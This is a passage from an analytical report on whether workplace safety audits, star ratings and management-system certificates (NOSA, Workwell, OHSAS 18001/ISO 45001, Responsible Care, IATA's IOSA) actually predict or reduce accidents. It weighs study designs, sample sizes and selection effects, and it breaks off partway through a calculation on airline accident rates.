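The Royal Commission on the Pike River disaster found in 2012 that in the 48 days before the explosion there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels, an average of one a day. The reports continued until the morning of the explosion. Unlike an injury rate, they concerned the hazard that caused it.

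The directors did not act on the readings, largely because they had not asked for this kind of information. They received figures on injuries and lost time, but nothing to show that ventilation and gas monitoring worked. The board's health and safety committee had not met for 13 months. Four days before the explosion, the mine's manager told the directors that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a serious problem. The Commission said the directors had assumed that managers would tell them about any major trouble.

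Several outsiders had examined the mine:

- **Government inspectors** visited every few months, most recently on 2 November 2010. They dealt with particular problems but did not systematically check the mine's safety systems. The Department of Labour had only two mine inspectors for the whole country.
- **The state accident insurer** ran a voluntary audit scheme for general workplace safety, covering subjects such as training, hazard registers and injury reporting. Pike River passed and earned a discount on its premiums.
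- **A mining consultant** checked compliance for the company in early 2010 and found faults in ventilation and in the control of gas and coal dust.
- **Surveyors for the company's property insurers** visited in mid-2010. They warned that Pike River still had to assess the hazards of its water-jet method, including gas and the blast of air that follows a roof collapse.

The consultant and the surveyors therefore got much closer to the main hazard than the state insurer's auditors or the inspectors, but they could only advise. The Department of Labour could have closed the mine, and the Commission concluded that it should have kept it closed until the safety systems were adequate. Instead, the department assumed the company was obeying the law, despite ample evidence that it was not.

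### Comparing the three cases

Each case mainly illustrates a different route to disaster, or to near-disaster at Davis-Besse.

| Site | Official view beforehand | Main route | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Favourable rating, wrong | Inspectors saw the signs but missed the hazard | False statements to the regulator in 2001 |
| Upper Big Branch | Very unfavourable record, right | Inspectors found hazards that managers did not fix for good | Concealment; some hazards missed |
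| Pike River | No overall rating; a general safety audit passed | The main hazard was largely outside the scope of official checks | Advisers' warnings not acted on in time |

Upper Big Branch would count as a case in which inspection predicted disaster. Its record of withdrawal orders would have given an insurer good reason to refuse cover or charge a very high premium. Yet the record did not prevent the explosion, because managers could go on as before while they appealed the penalties. Better inspectors would have helped at Davis-Besse, but Upper Big Branch more urgently needed penalties that took effect before the appeals ended.

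Pike River is harder to classify because its reviewers looked at different things and reached different conclusions. A researcher would count the mine as sound from the state insurer's audit alone, but might count it as unsound from the consultant's findings. Researchers who compare audit results with accident records have to classify every site as sound or unsound, and what they find may depend heavily on which audit they use.

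## Studies that compare audit scores with accident records

Scored audits avoid part of the difficulty with Pike River because they give each site a single score that researchers can compare with its accident record. Companies have bought such audits since the 1970s, but few researchers have made this comparison.

### How a site earns its stars

The International Loss Control Institute, an American organisation, published the first manual of its International Safety Rating in 1978. According to the Institute for Work & Health, auditors used up to 627 questions for a site seeking the top rating and as few as 100 for one seeking a lower rating. A version for mines had almost 1,000 questions.

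South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) built its Five-Star System on similar ideas. *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety* (Hedlund, 2014) describes the version that NOSA used in the late 1990s. It had 72 elements, such as good stacking and storage, divided into about 300 components, each worth a set number of points. For stacking, auditors checked that no stack was more than three times as high as its shortest side. They also asked who was responsible for stacking and how managers knew that person was qualified. A site's effort score was the percentage of the maximum points that it earned.

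A site's star rating also depended on its recent injuries. Auditors counted the incidents, usually over the previous 365 days, that had made someone miss at least one workday or shift. To earn its rating, the site had to meet the thresholds for both its audit score and its injuries.

| Stars | Minimum effort score | Maximum disabling incidents per 200,000 hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 1 |
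| 4 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 61% | 3 |
| 2 | 51% | 4 |
| 1 | 40% | 5 |

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a factory with an effort score of 95% and three disabling incidents per 100 workers in a year would get three stars. Part of any correlation between stars and injuries is therefore built in. A site with many recorded injuries cannot have five stars, so some correlation would appear even if the rest of the audit were worthless. The built-in part may still help to forecast accidents, because past injuries are some guide to future ones, but an insurer could make that forecast from the injury record without an audit.

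The way the schemes award points can also be a problem. In 1988, Eisner and Leger found that the mining version of the International Safety Rating gave 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for whether auditors saw people following the rules. It covered minor hazards in detail but left out some major mining hazards.

### The dispute over South African mines

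Eisner and Leger compared audit star ratings with accident records at 33 mining sites in 1985 and 1986. Sites with more stars had slightly lower death rates, with correlations of −0.14 in the first year and −0.23 in the second. They did no better on reportable injuries, where the correlations were 0.07 and 0.02. None of the four correlations was statistically significant.

The study was too small to show that star ratings don't work, though later writers often cited it as evidence of that. Even if all 33 sites supplied data in both years, a correlation of −0.23 is compatible with a true value between −0.53 and 0.12. The ratings also varied little. In 1986, 58% of mines had five stars and another 27% had four. Hedlund makes both objections, arguing that the lack of a correlation could come from the data and the test rather than from the rating scheme.

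Eisner and Leger had also noticed the bunching but explained it differently. A mine needed at least 90% in every element to get five stars, which they considered close to perfection, yet several five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. They suspected, without proof, that the auditors were biased. If they were right, better auditors might have fixed the scheme, but the stars mines actually held would have been a poor guide to safety.

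They also noted that injury rates at top-rated mines were falling while death rates stayed the same. They thought mines were probably reporting fewer injuries to protect their ratings, since a minor injury is much easier to leave out of the records than a death.

In 1991 Guastello reanalysed accident data from South African gold mines, Australian coal mines and North American companies, and concluded that the International Safety Rating "has no discernible effect on accident rates". He retracted his significance tests in 1993, so his paper is weak evidence either way. Hedlund thinks that the analysis also risked missing a real effect, but notes that this was not the reason for the retraction.

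The Leon Commission, a public inquiry into safety in South African mines, accepted in its 1995 report that rating systems might have helped at some mines but found no basis for encouraging others to adopt them. One reason was that very large disasters kept happening at highly rated mines. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 85% of mines had four or five stars. Even if low-rated mines of the same size had been twice as dangerous, about three quarters of disasters would have happened at highly rated ones.

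The Commission's other reason was that the systems had made no perceptible difference to the overall level of deaths and major injuries. This is evidence against the claim that ratings made mines safer, but the ratings could still have identified which mines were safer.

### Serious injuries at NOSA-rated factories

Hedlund wrote to all 399 manufacturing companies he could identify as having had a NOSA rating between 1997 and 1999, and received 234 usable replies. He asked only about deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb, because companies report these more reliably than minor injuries.

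The table gives his results, with rates per 10,000 workers per year. NOSCAR is an elite award for which five-star companies competed.

| Rating | Deaths | Death rate | Permanently disabling injuries | Disabling injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars or fewer | 5 | 1.19 | 26 | 10.0 |
| Four stars | 15 | 1.50 | 28 | 3.75 |
| Five stars | 9 | 0.86 | 45 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.43 |

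Hedlund concludes that the stars are "a sound although imperfect predictor of injury rates", but the figures for disabling injuries support a narrower claim. Companies with three stars or fewer had more than twice the rate of companies with four or five, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate differed little between four-star and five-star companies, and was slightly lower for those with four.

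The evidence on deaths is more fragile. The downward trend that Hedlund reports depends on the NOSCAR companies, which had no deaths. A company that had a death could not compete for the award, and a holder that had one lost it, so the rules partly explain the zero. Counting NOSCAR and five-star companies together is fairer. Together they had 0.60 deaths per 10,000 workers per year, compared with 1.41 at companies with four stars or fewer. If the ratings were unrelated to deaths, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. But most of the difference disappears if four-star companies are moved to the upper group, which makes the rates 0.96 and 1.19.

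Hedlund also compared ratings and injuries from the same calendar years, so some of the injuries happened before the audit. His results show that highly rated companies had fewer serious injuries around the time of the audit, but not how well a rating predicts injuries in the following year.

Another difficulty is that about a third of the companies lacked an audit rating for at least one of the three years. Hedlund filled many of these gaps using ratings from neighbouring years. For example, he counted a company as five-star in 1998, when it had a death and no audit, because it had five stars in 1997 and 1999. Without this correction, the death would have been left out of the five-star record.

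Some companies may skip audits because someone has died. While observing NOSA audits, Hedlund came across a safety officer who had hidden the deaths of two contractors from the auditors by letting the company's rating lapse. Auditors normally looked back only 365 days, so a company that waited long enough could return with a clean record. An insurer who sees a gap in a company's ratings should ask what happened in that year.

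Most respondents said they could not hide a sensitive safety issue from a NOSA auditor. Those who said they could were more likely to admit that safety took second place when they were busy, yet their companies' ratings were not significantly lower. This suggests that some companies with poor attitudes to safety deceived the auditors. Companies with low ratings were less likely to return the questionnaire, so the survey may have missed some of the worst ones.

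### Audits and worker surveys in Ontario

A much larger study, *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data* (Robson, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017), analysed audits of 1,240 firms by Ontario's Workwell programme between 2007 and 2010. The auditors scored 122 items in 17 elements of health and safety management. Scores for items within the same element tended to be consistent, but the scores generally did not predict a firm's later compensation claims.

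Low statistical power is a much less plausible explanation here than it is for the mines. In a simple comparison, a study of 1,240 firms has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.08. A better explanation is that firms with bad scores may have fixed their problems before these led to claims. Claims also depend on whether injured workers apply for compensation. Even so, a customer would have had little reason to rely on Workwell scores to choose the safer of two firms.

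A small study of Ontario mines was more encouraging. The Government of Ontario describes a trial audit that used questionnaires to assess how well responsibility for safety worked at six mines, from miners up to directors. Mines with higher average scores had fewer injuries that needed medical treatment. A measure based only on miners' answers was also strongly related to injuries, but the auditors had asked one of its two questions at only four of the mines. They compared the scores with existing injury records, so they did not test whether the scores predicted later injuries either. Some miners may have given low scores because they had seen many colleagues hurt.

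Other surveys of workers have also correlated with injury rates. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems*, cite work by Carder and Ragan, who surveyed staff at 12 sites of one company. The correlation between survey scores and three-year injury rates was −0.87, far stronger than any of the correlations for star ratings. Employees' answers were more closely related to injuries than managers' answers were. Twelve sites in one company are a narrow basis for a general claim, but the result gives auditors a reason to spend more time talking to workers and less time reviewing files.

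According to Hedlund, a 2007 systematic review led by Lynda Robson found only one study of adequate quality that related changes in audit scores to changes in injuries or other health outcomes. The company in that study also ran an aggressive programme to get injured people back to work, which can improve the figures without preventing any injuries. The Institute for Work & Health describes a study of 11 companies, some with high accident rates and some with low. The low-accident companies had better average audit scores in seven of ten comparisons, and the clearest differences were in the sections on hazard control and on accident investigation and reporting.

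### Whether two auditors would give the same score

Scores cannot predict accidents well if they depend heavily on who does the audit. Kuusisto, a Finnish researcher, checked whether they do by auditing six American workplaces and comparing his ratings with those of local company staff. He measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.46. Agreement was better, at 0.36 to 0.83, between his ratings of three Finnish companies and those of his own safety students.

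Experienced auditors did no better in a 2003 study by Dyjack and colleagues. Two auditors, who had both helped design the audit and had more than 15 years' experience, spent a day at each of four workplaces. The kappa values for their agreement were between 0.12 and 0.28. Conditions were harder than usual because the auditors had little time and could not discuss what they saw. Their overall scores for each workplace were closer, differing by at most about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. But neither auditor was consistently stricter, so a company could not correct for the difference by adjusting one auditor's scores.

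The effect on a study of audits and accidents is easy to calculate. Suppose that the true quality of safety management has a correlation of 0.5 with accident rates, and that two auditors' scores for the same sites have a correlation of 0.36. The correlation between one auditor's scores and accident rates would then be:

0.5 × √0.36 = 0.30

The researcher would need about 85 sites instead of about 30 to detect the relationship, so unreliable scoring is another reason why small studies may find none.

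Audit programmes can measure how consistent scores are between auditors by having two people score the same site separately. Kotisalo describes such a trial by Tukes, the Finnish safety regulator, in which pairs of inspectors tested a new 67-question scoring system in five inspections.

### Tests against leaks and other process accidents

The studies discussed so far concern injuries and individual deaths. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and its partners developed audits aimed at major leaks. Hurst and Ratcliffe describe the basis of one, STATAS, in *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique*. Researchers classified 921 pipework failures and 230 vessel failures by immediate cause, the stage of the plant's life at which the fault arose, and the check that should have caught it. Of the vessel failures, 29% came from design faults that hazard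 studies had not caught, and 24% arose in normal operation, where a human factors review could have prevented them.

In *Research Models of Safety Management of Onshore Major Hazards*, Hurst, Bellamy and Wright proposed using these percentages as weights, so that the review of design hazards would count for 29% of a score for vessels. These weights have a better basis than the points in the International Safety Rating, whose manual apparently gave no reason for them. Many failures begin with a poor hazard study, but auditors may not be able to recognise one.

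In an early test, *A Comparative Study of the Management Effectiveness*, Williams and Hurst (1992) used an older audit called MANAGER on two technically similar sites. They predicted that one site posed about twice the major hazard risk of the other, and the companies' accident data then suggested that its occupational safety was about half as good. However, a random guess would pick the safer of two sites half the time, and the data covered work injuries rather than leaks.

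A later audit, PRIMA, examined eight areas, including hazard reviews, maintenance and the supervision of operations. *Measures of Safety Management Performance and Attitudes to Safety* (Hurst, 1996) compared PRIMA results with accident data from six major hazard sites in four European countries. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the study found no robust correlation between the audit results and either leaks or lost-time injuries, and Hurst considered the accident data poor. The study also reported strong support for a questionnaire on attitudes to safety.

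Six sites were far too few to test PRIMA. With that number, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and there were probably few leaks. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that a British major hazard site reported a dangerous loss of containment about once in ten years. At that rate, six sites together would report about three such releases in five years.

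In a study of 13 offshore oil and gas companies by Mearns and colleagues, installations with better safety auditing reported fewer dangerous occurrences in the first year but not in the second. That year, installations with stronger management commitment reported more dangerous occurrences. This may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many combinations of scores and outcomes, or it may be because committed managers encourage reporting. Behari (2019), who studied hydrocarbon leak history and audit results alongside interviews and a survey, found that fear and blame were associated with inadequate incident reporting.

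Rosenthal and colleagues proposed a case-control study instead. American companies had reported 1,970 process accidents at 15,430 facilities over five years, so researchers could apply an audit or survey to 100 facilities that had had an accident and 100 similar ones that had not. A study of that size would probably detect the difference if 70% of the accident sites and 50% of the others failed. Its main weaknesses are that managers may have changed the site after the accident, and that an auditor who knows about the accident may look harder for faults. The researchers also suggested following the same 200 sites for another five years, which would avoid these problems, but at the average accident rate the sites would have only about 26 accidents in that time.

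### Which scores predicted which outcomes

| Score | Outcome | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Safety Rating stars | Deaths in mines | 33 sites | Weak and uncertain correlation |
| International Safety Rating stars | Reportable injuries in mines | 33 sites | No visible relation |
| NOSA stars | Permanently disabling injuries | 234 companies | More than twice the rate at three stars or fewer; little difference above that |
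| NOSA stars | Deaths | 234 companies | Less than half the rate at five stars or NOSCAR, but sensitive to the grouping |
| Workwell scores | Later compensation claims | 1,240 firms | Generally no prediction |
| PRIMA scores | Leaks and lost-time injuries | 6 sites | No robust correlation; far too few sites |

The best evidence in favour of audit scores is that companies with low NOSA ratings had more disabling injuries. An insurer could reasonably charge two- and three-star companies more for injury cover, but would have little reason to charge a four-star company more than a five-star one. These studies give no basis for adjusting premiums for explosions and other major process accidents.

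Even the NOSA result may reflect the injury record more than the audit. Separating the two would require the effort scores alone. If, among companies with the same past injury rate, those with higher effort scores went on to have fewer serious injuries, the audit would have added information beyond the injury record.

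## Comparisons of certified and uncertified companies

Unlike an audit score, certification is a yes-or-no measure. It is also far more common than the scored audits in NOSA's or Ontario's schemes, so researchers can compare thousands of certified companies with uncertified ones, often using official injury records.

### What a certificate attests

The best-known management standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment, and ISO 45001 occupational health and safety. ISO 45001 appeared in 2018 to replace OHSAS 18001, which certifiers from 15 countries had helped write in the late 1990s. Companies had until the old standard expired in 2021 to switch, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety. Most of the research concerns OHSAS 18001.

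None of these standards sets a maximum number of injuries, defects or tonnes of emissions. An ISO 45001 certificate means that an outside auditor found a working system for identifying hazards, setting objectives, training staff and correcting faults. A company with a high injury rate can be certified if it has such a system.

The company chooses its certifier and pays the fee. Researchers have tested by experiment how this arrangement affects auditors. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a full audit before issuing it, a shorter check about once a year, and another full audit before renewing it. For most of the year, nobody from outside is checking whether staff follow the system.

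### How researchers separate selection from treatment

Certified companies may be safer because certification improves safety (the treatment effect) or because safer companies seek certificates (the selection effect). To separate the two, researchers usually begin by matching each certified company with uncertified ones that looked similar before certification, for example in industry, size and past injuries. Matching can account only for recorded characteristics, and databases do not record whether a plant manager cares about safety.

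The next step, difference-in-differences, compares how each group changed over time. Suppose the two groups had these numbers of injuries per 100 workers, which are invented:

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified companies | 5.0 | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| Uncertified companies | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The gap of 1.0 existed before any company was certified, so it is a selection effect. Injuries then fell in both groups, but they fell by 0.8 more at certified companies, and only this extra fall can be a treatment effect. An insurer can use the whole gap of 1.8 to forecast injuries, but only the 0.8 is a reason to make certification compulsory.

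Comparing changes in injuries at certified and uncertified companies assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. This assumption fails if a new director both improves safety and applies for a certificate. It also fails if companies apply after an unusually bad year, since their injuries would probably have fallen anyway. Either case would make certification look more effective than it is.

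### Certificates for occupational safety

The best evidence that certification prevents injuries comes from the United States. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers for 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that went on to get an OHSAS 18001 certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimate that certification then reduced all cases by a further 20% and cases serious enough for the worker to change jobs or duties by 24%. A customer choosing between two similar American suppliers therefore had good reason to prefer the certified one.

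The Danish study *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched uncertified workplaces. Two years before certification, the certified workplaces already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower. Because the gap barely changed, the study found a selection effect but did not find a treatment effect. However, the early gap may be partly a benefit of certification, because a company has to improve its safety management before it can pass the audit. The researchers could not distinguish this benefit from selection.

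The Danish result is less precise than it looks. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the two estimates as independent, puts the true change in the gap between a fall in relative risk of about 17% and a rise of about 18%. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but is less likely to have missed one as large as the American estimate.

Danish law may also have reduced the measured benefit. Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen explain in *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark* that from 2001 certified companies were exempt from the government's initial safety inspection. In practice, certifiers took over the inspection of these companies unless someone reported an accident or a work-related illness. OHSAS 18001 gained the same status in 2005. The Danish comparison was therefore partly between certified companies and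 companies inspected by the government. If both certification and government inspection help, the difference between the groups could be close to zero.

Certified Danish workplaces appear to put more effort into safety than uncertified ones. In *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 workplaces and found that those with certificates reported doing more. But the workplaces were describing themselves, and companies that have just prepared for an audit have had practice describing their safety efforts.

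In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification. It improved more where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. This is encouraging for hazardous industries, since refineries and chemical plants fit that description, but 211 companies are far too few to show whether certification prevents major accidents.

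### Why simple comparisons disagree

Comparisons at a single point in time give much less consistent results. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019) used a government survey, published in 2010, in which managers at 5,147 Spanish companies reported accidents from the previous two years.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Uncertified companies |
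|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The higher average death rate among certified companies does not show that they are more deadly places to work. The difference in deaths was the only one of the three that was statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for industry and size. But they averaged each company's own rate, so deaths in tiny companies count for a great deal. A single death at a certified company with five employees would add about 0.1 to the certified average, which is twice the average for uncertified companies.

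The survey also classed a surprisingly high share of the companies, 37%, as certified. In Italy a decade later, only 22% of companies with over 250 employees had a certificate, and most companies in the Spanish sample had far fewer employees than that. The researchers could not check every manager's answer against outside data, so some managers may have claimed certificates that their companies did not have.

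A more reliable finding is that certification was more common in dangerous industries. Across 51 Spanish industries, the share of certified companies correlated at about 0.6 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think that companies under scrutiny for their accidents may seek a certificate to improve their image. This is compatible with the American and Danish results, because certification can be more common in dangerous industries even if the safest companies within each industry are the ones that get certified. An analyst who ignores industry would then underestimate how much safer certified companies are than their direct competitors.

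The largest comparison is from Italy, and it is the only one here that covers the change to ISO 45001. Inail's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) compares about 26,000 certified companies with a corresponding group of uncertified ones from 2017 to 2021. Inail is Italy's public insurer against work accidents, so it has accident records for both groups. The table shows how much lower the certified companies' accident frequency and severity were in some of the more hazardous industries.

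| Industry | Frequency | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, plastics and paper | 40.9% lower | 14.0% lower |
| Mining and non-metallic minerals | 34.0% lower | 26.5% lower |
| Electricity, gas and fuels | 30.2% lower | 31.0% lower |
| Transport and storage | 20.4% lower | 38.5% lower |
| Construction | 18.9% lower | 23.6% lower |
| All industries | 22.6% lower | 29.2% lower |

Inail concludes that a company's accident frequency falls by almost a quarter when it adopts a certified system, but its comparison shows only a difference between certified and uncertified companies. Safer companies may have been more likely to get certified, as in Denmark. Inail also infers that management systems prevent severe accidents better than minor ones, but in the chemical industry the difference in severity was only about a third of the difference in frequency.

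Inail's partner in the research was Accredia, which accredits Italy's certifiers and so has an interest in a favourable result. An independent analysis of the same data would be valuable for that reason, and because few other countries have so many certified companies covered by a single insurer.

There is less evidence on ISO 45001 alone. *Enhancing OSH Performance* reports significantly better safety figures at certified organisations, based on environmental, social and governance data. Viswanathan and colleagues call their results promising for ISO 45001 because it builds on OHSAS 18001. This is reasonable, but if more companies now get certified because customers demand it, certification may be a weaker indicator of which ones are safest.

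### Quality and environmental certificates

ISO 9001 is about product quality, but an orderly production line may also be safer. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tested this with a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California, matched on injury costs in the previous two years and other factors. An earlier version of the paper (2008) reports that companies became more likely to have no injury claims in the years after they adopted the standard, but their total and average injury costs showed no clear change.

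If certification had prevented many serious injuries, claim costs should have fallen, though a few expensive claims could hide a moderate fall. The certified companies may have prevented only injuries that led to inexpensive claims, or their workers may have stopped claiming for such injuries. Certified companies were also much less likely to go out of business, which complicates the comparison because a company that closes has no further injuries to count.

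*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compares 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% increase in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower rate of work injuries, so doubling the certificates would correspond to a rate about 3% lower. Countries that gain certificates are often changing in other ways, such as moving workers from farms and building sites into modern factories, so even this small difference may not be due to certification.

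Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash reported in 2005 that American plants certified to ISO 14001 complied better with air pollution law and cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. Other researchers found that polluters were especially likely to seek environmental certificates. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study of 3,152 car-industry suppliers in North America, in which companies that had to report toxic emissions were more likely to have ISO 14001. They also cite research showing that the standard's benefits depend largely on whether managers and employees use it in their daily work, which a customer can't tell from the certificate alone.

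### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 to improve the industry's poor public image. Members had to follow codes of conduct on production safety and pollution prevention. For most of its first fifteen years, the programme did not require anyone outside the industry to check whether they did.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox described the programme in *Industry self-regulation without sanctions* (2000). Lenox told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that they had looked at 1,500 chemical companies, adjusting for plant size and products, and that members had reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. He pointed out that joining cost little and that the association could not enforce its codes.

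*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why such programmes can fail. The companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to join, and a member that does nothing still benefits from the programme's good reputation. A later comparison, *Does self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger), also found that members had not cut pollution relative to similar companies outside the programme.

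The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and reported that membership reduced accidents. To deal with selection, they used pressure from regulators over pollution, which they assumed pushed companies to join for reasons unrelated to accidents. If companies under such pressure joined more often and then had fewer accidents, membership is a plausible explanation. The method fails if the pressure also reduces accidents directly, for example because a company that replaces leaking valves to cut its emissions also prevents fires.

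Members could have prevented accidents without cutting pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people elsewhere, so even a company that joined mainly for its reputation would have had a selfish reason to use the programme's advice on accidents. The studies also used different methods to account for selection, so their results might differ even if both outcomes had improved equally.

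We can learn little about auditing from the accident result, however, because the data end before the association made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members before and after that change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect of certification.

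Their study was large, but accidents are rare. At the average American rate of about 2.6 process accidents per 100 facilities a year, their 10,315 yearly observations would include about 260 accidents. If these were split evenly among four groups (members and non-members, before and after 2005), each group would have about 65. A comparison of that size would reliably detect an effect only if certification cut the accident rate by about half. The result counts against a benefit that large, but a 20% reduction, like the one in the American injury study, could have gone undetected.

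### Safety management systems in high-hazard transport

Since 2009, Australia has required airlines with scheduled passenger services to have a safety management system, and it has similar rules for ships and railways. In 2012 its transport accident investigator published *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (Thomas, 2012). Thomas searched for research since 1980 and found 2,009 articles, but only 37 measured a safety outcome in a way that met his criteria.

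Of those 37, 23 were about ordinary work injuries and 14 were about rare major accidents. Only four of the 14 used objective measures, while the others relied on questionnaire answers about safety. Two of the four were the small studies of PRIMA and of offshore companies, in which better audit results did not consistently go with fewer accidents. A third found no real relationship between everyday safety and major accidents. Three studies covered aviation, two covered shipping and none covered rail. The accident records of airlines on an industry safety register have since provided a better test.

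The review's summary nevertheless says that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but its more detailed discussion says that even the most recent research could not adequately answer the question. The favourable statement is based mainly on evidence about work injuries. Two studies found lower accident rates at companies with certified systems, but one covered only eight Indian chemical companies, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe its results as better safety practices and behaviour.

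Thomas also gives an argument for safety management systems that doesn't depend on accident statistics. He compares some parts of them to parachutes, which nobody has tested in a randomised trial because their benefit is obvious. For example, a company can hardly prevent an accident from happening again without finding out what caused it. This argument supports investigating accidents, but it is a much weaker reason to trust a certificate, since the auditor may have checked only that an investigation procedure exists.

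Thomas worries that companies keep adding new elements to their systems and rarely remove any. Since no one knows which elements matter most, managers may spread their time and money over all of them and neglect the important ones. Auditing every element would make this worse if a missing document counted as much as a faulty alarm.

The Responsible Care research comes closest to testing whether outside certification is related to serious accidents, but it doesn't separate disasters from other serious accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of their research, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran count accidents that kill at least one person or put at least three in hospital. A single worker's fatal fall therefore counts the same as a disaster, as it does in the studies of American mines.

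## Airline safety audits and accident rates

Crashes are very rare, but airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year and have enough lesser accidents to compare audited airlines with others. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the main audit and publishes this comparison. For 2025, it reported 0.98 accidents per million flights at airlines on its audit register and 2.55 at other airlines (IATA, 2026).

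### How the audit works

IATA made its Operational Safety Audit a condition of membership in 2006. The audit has 916 standards, and 449 airlines are registered, 94 of them non-members (IATA fact sheet, 2026). Lillywhite writes in *The future of safety-auditing* that many of the standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. They cover subjects such as pilot licences, airworthiness, dangerous goods and safety management. Non-members have a commercial reason to register, because regulators in the United States, the European Union and China use the audit when approving partnerships with foreign airlines.

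IATA used to accredit outside firms to conduct the audits. ARGUS (2024), one of those firms, said there were four. Gallagher (2023), an insurance broker, reported that IATA would phase them out and engage auditors directly from 2025. IATA requires flight operations auditors to have five years' recent experience as pilots of large aircraft and at least ten previous aviation audits.

An airline stays on the register for two years after an audit, according to the encyclopedia entry *IATA Operational Safety Audit*. To renew, it must correct any faults that would put it below a baseline of conformity with the standards. The register therefore lists only airlines that passed, and doesn't show which passed easily and which struggled. The airlines own the audit reports, which IATA shares only on request.

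IATA has been moving to a risk-based version of its IOSA audit since 2022. Instead of checking every standard each time, auditors now concentrate on the more critical ones, chosen according to the airline's operations, recent safety events and audit history (IATA, *Risk-Based IOSA Executive Brief*). They also assess how well the airline's safety systems work, which IATA calls "maturity", but an airline can pass with low maturity (IATA, 2023). The 229 risk-based audits in 2025 found, on average, twice as many breaches as conventional audits, despite covering fewer standards. This suggests that conventional audits missed many faults, although auditors who look mainly where trouble is likely would find more anyway.

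### Accidents at registered and unregistered airlines

The table uses IATA's *2024 Full Year Accident Update* (2025) for 2019–2023 and its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) for 2024 and 2025. Some of the flight counts for 2024 and 2025, and the 2024 accident rate for unregistered airlines, were calculated from other IATA figures.

| Year | Registered: accidents | Flights (millions) | Rate per million | Unregistered: accidents | Flights (millions) | Rate per million | Ratio of rates |
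|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 31 | 32.7 | 0.95 | 23 | 14.1 | 1.63 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 19 | 17.0 | 1.12 | 15 | 5.4 | 2.77 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 14 | 19.5 | 0.72 | 16 | 5.6 | 2.85 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 19 | 24.3 | 0.78 | 24 | 7.7 | 3.10 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 27 | 28.3 | 0.95 | 15 | 10.3 | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 31 | 28.4 | 1.09 | 23 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 30 | 30.6 | 0.98 | 21 | 8.2 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

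IATA counts an event as an accident if it kills someone or causes major structural damage above a set cost. Only eight of the 51 accidents in 2025 were fatal. Common types were tails striking the runway and landing gear problems.

The ratio for 2025 is less certain than it looks. If accidents follow a Poisson process, the uncertainty depends on the two counts, 30 and 21:

√(1/30 + 1/21) = 0.285

e^(1.96 × 0.285) = 1.75

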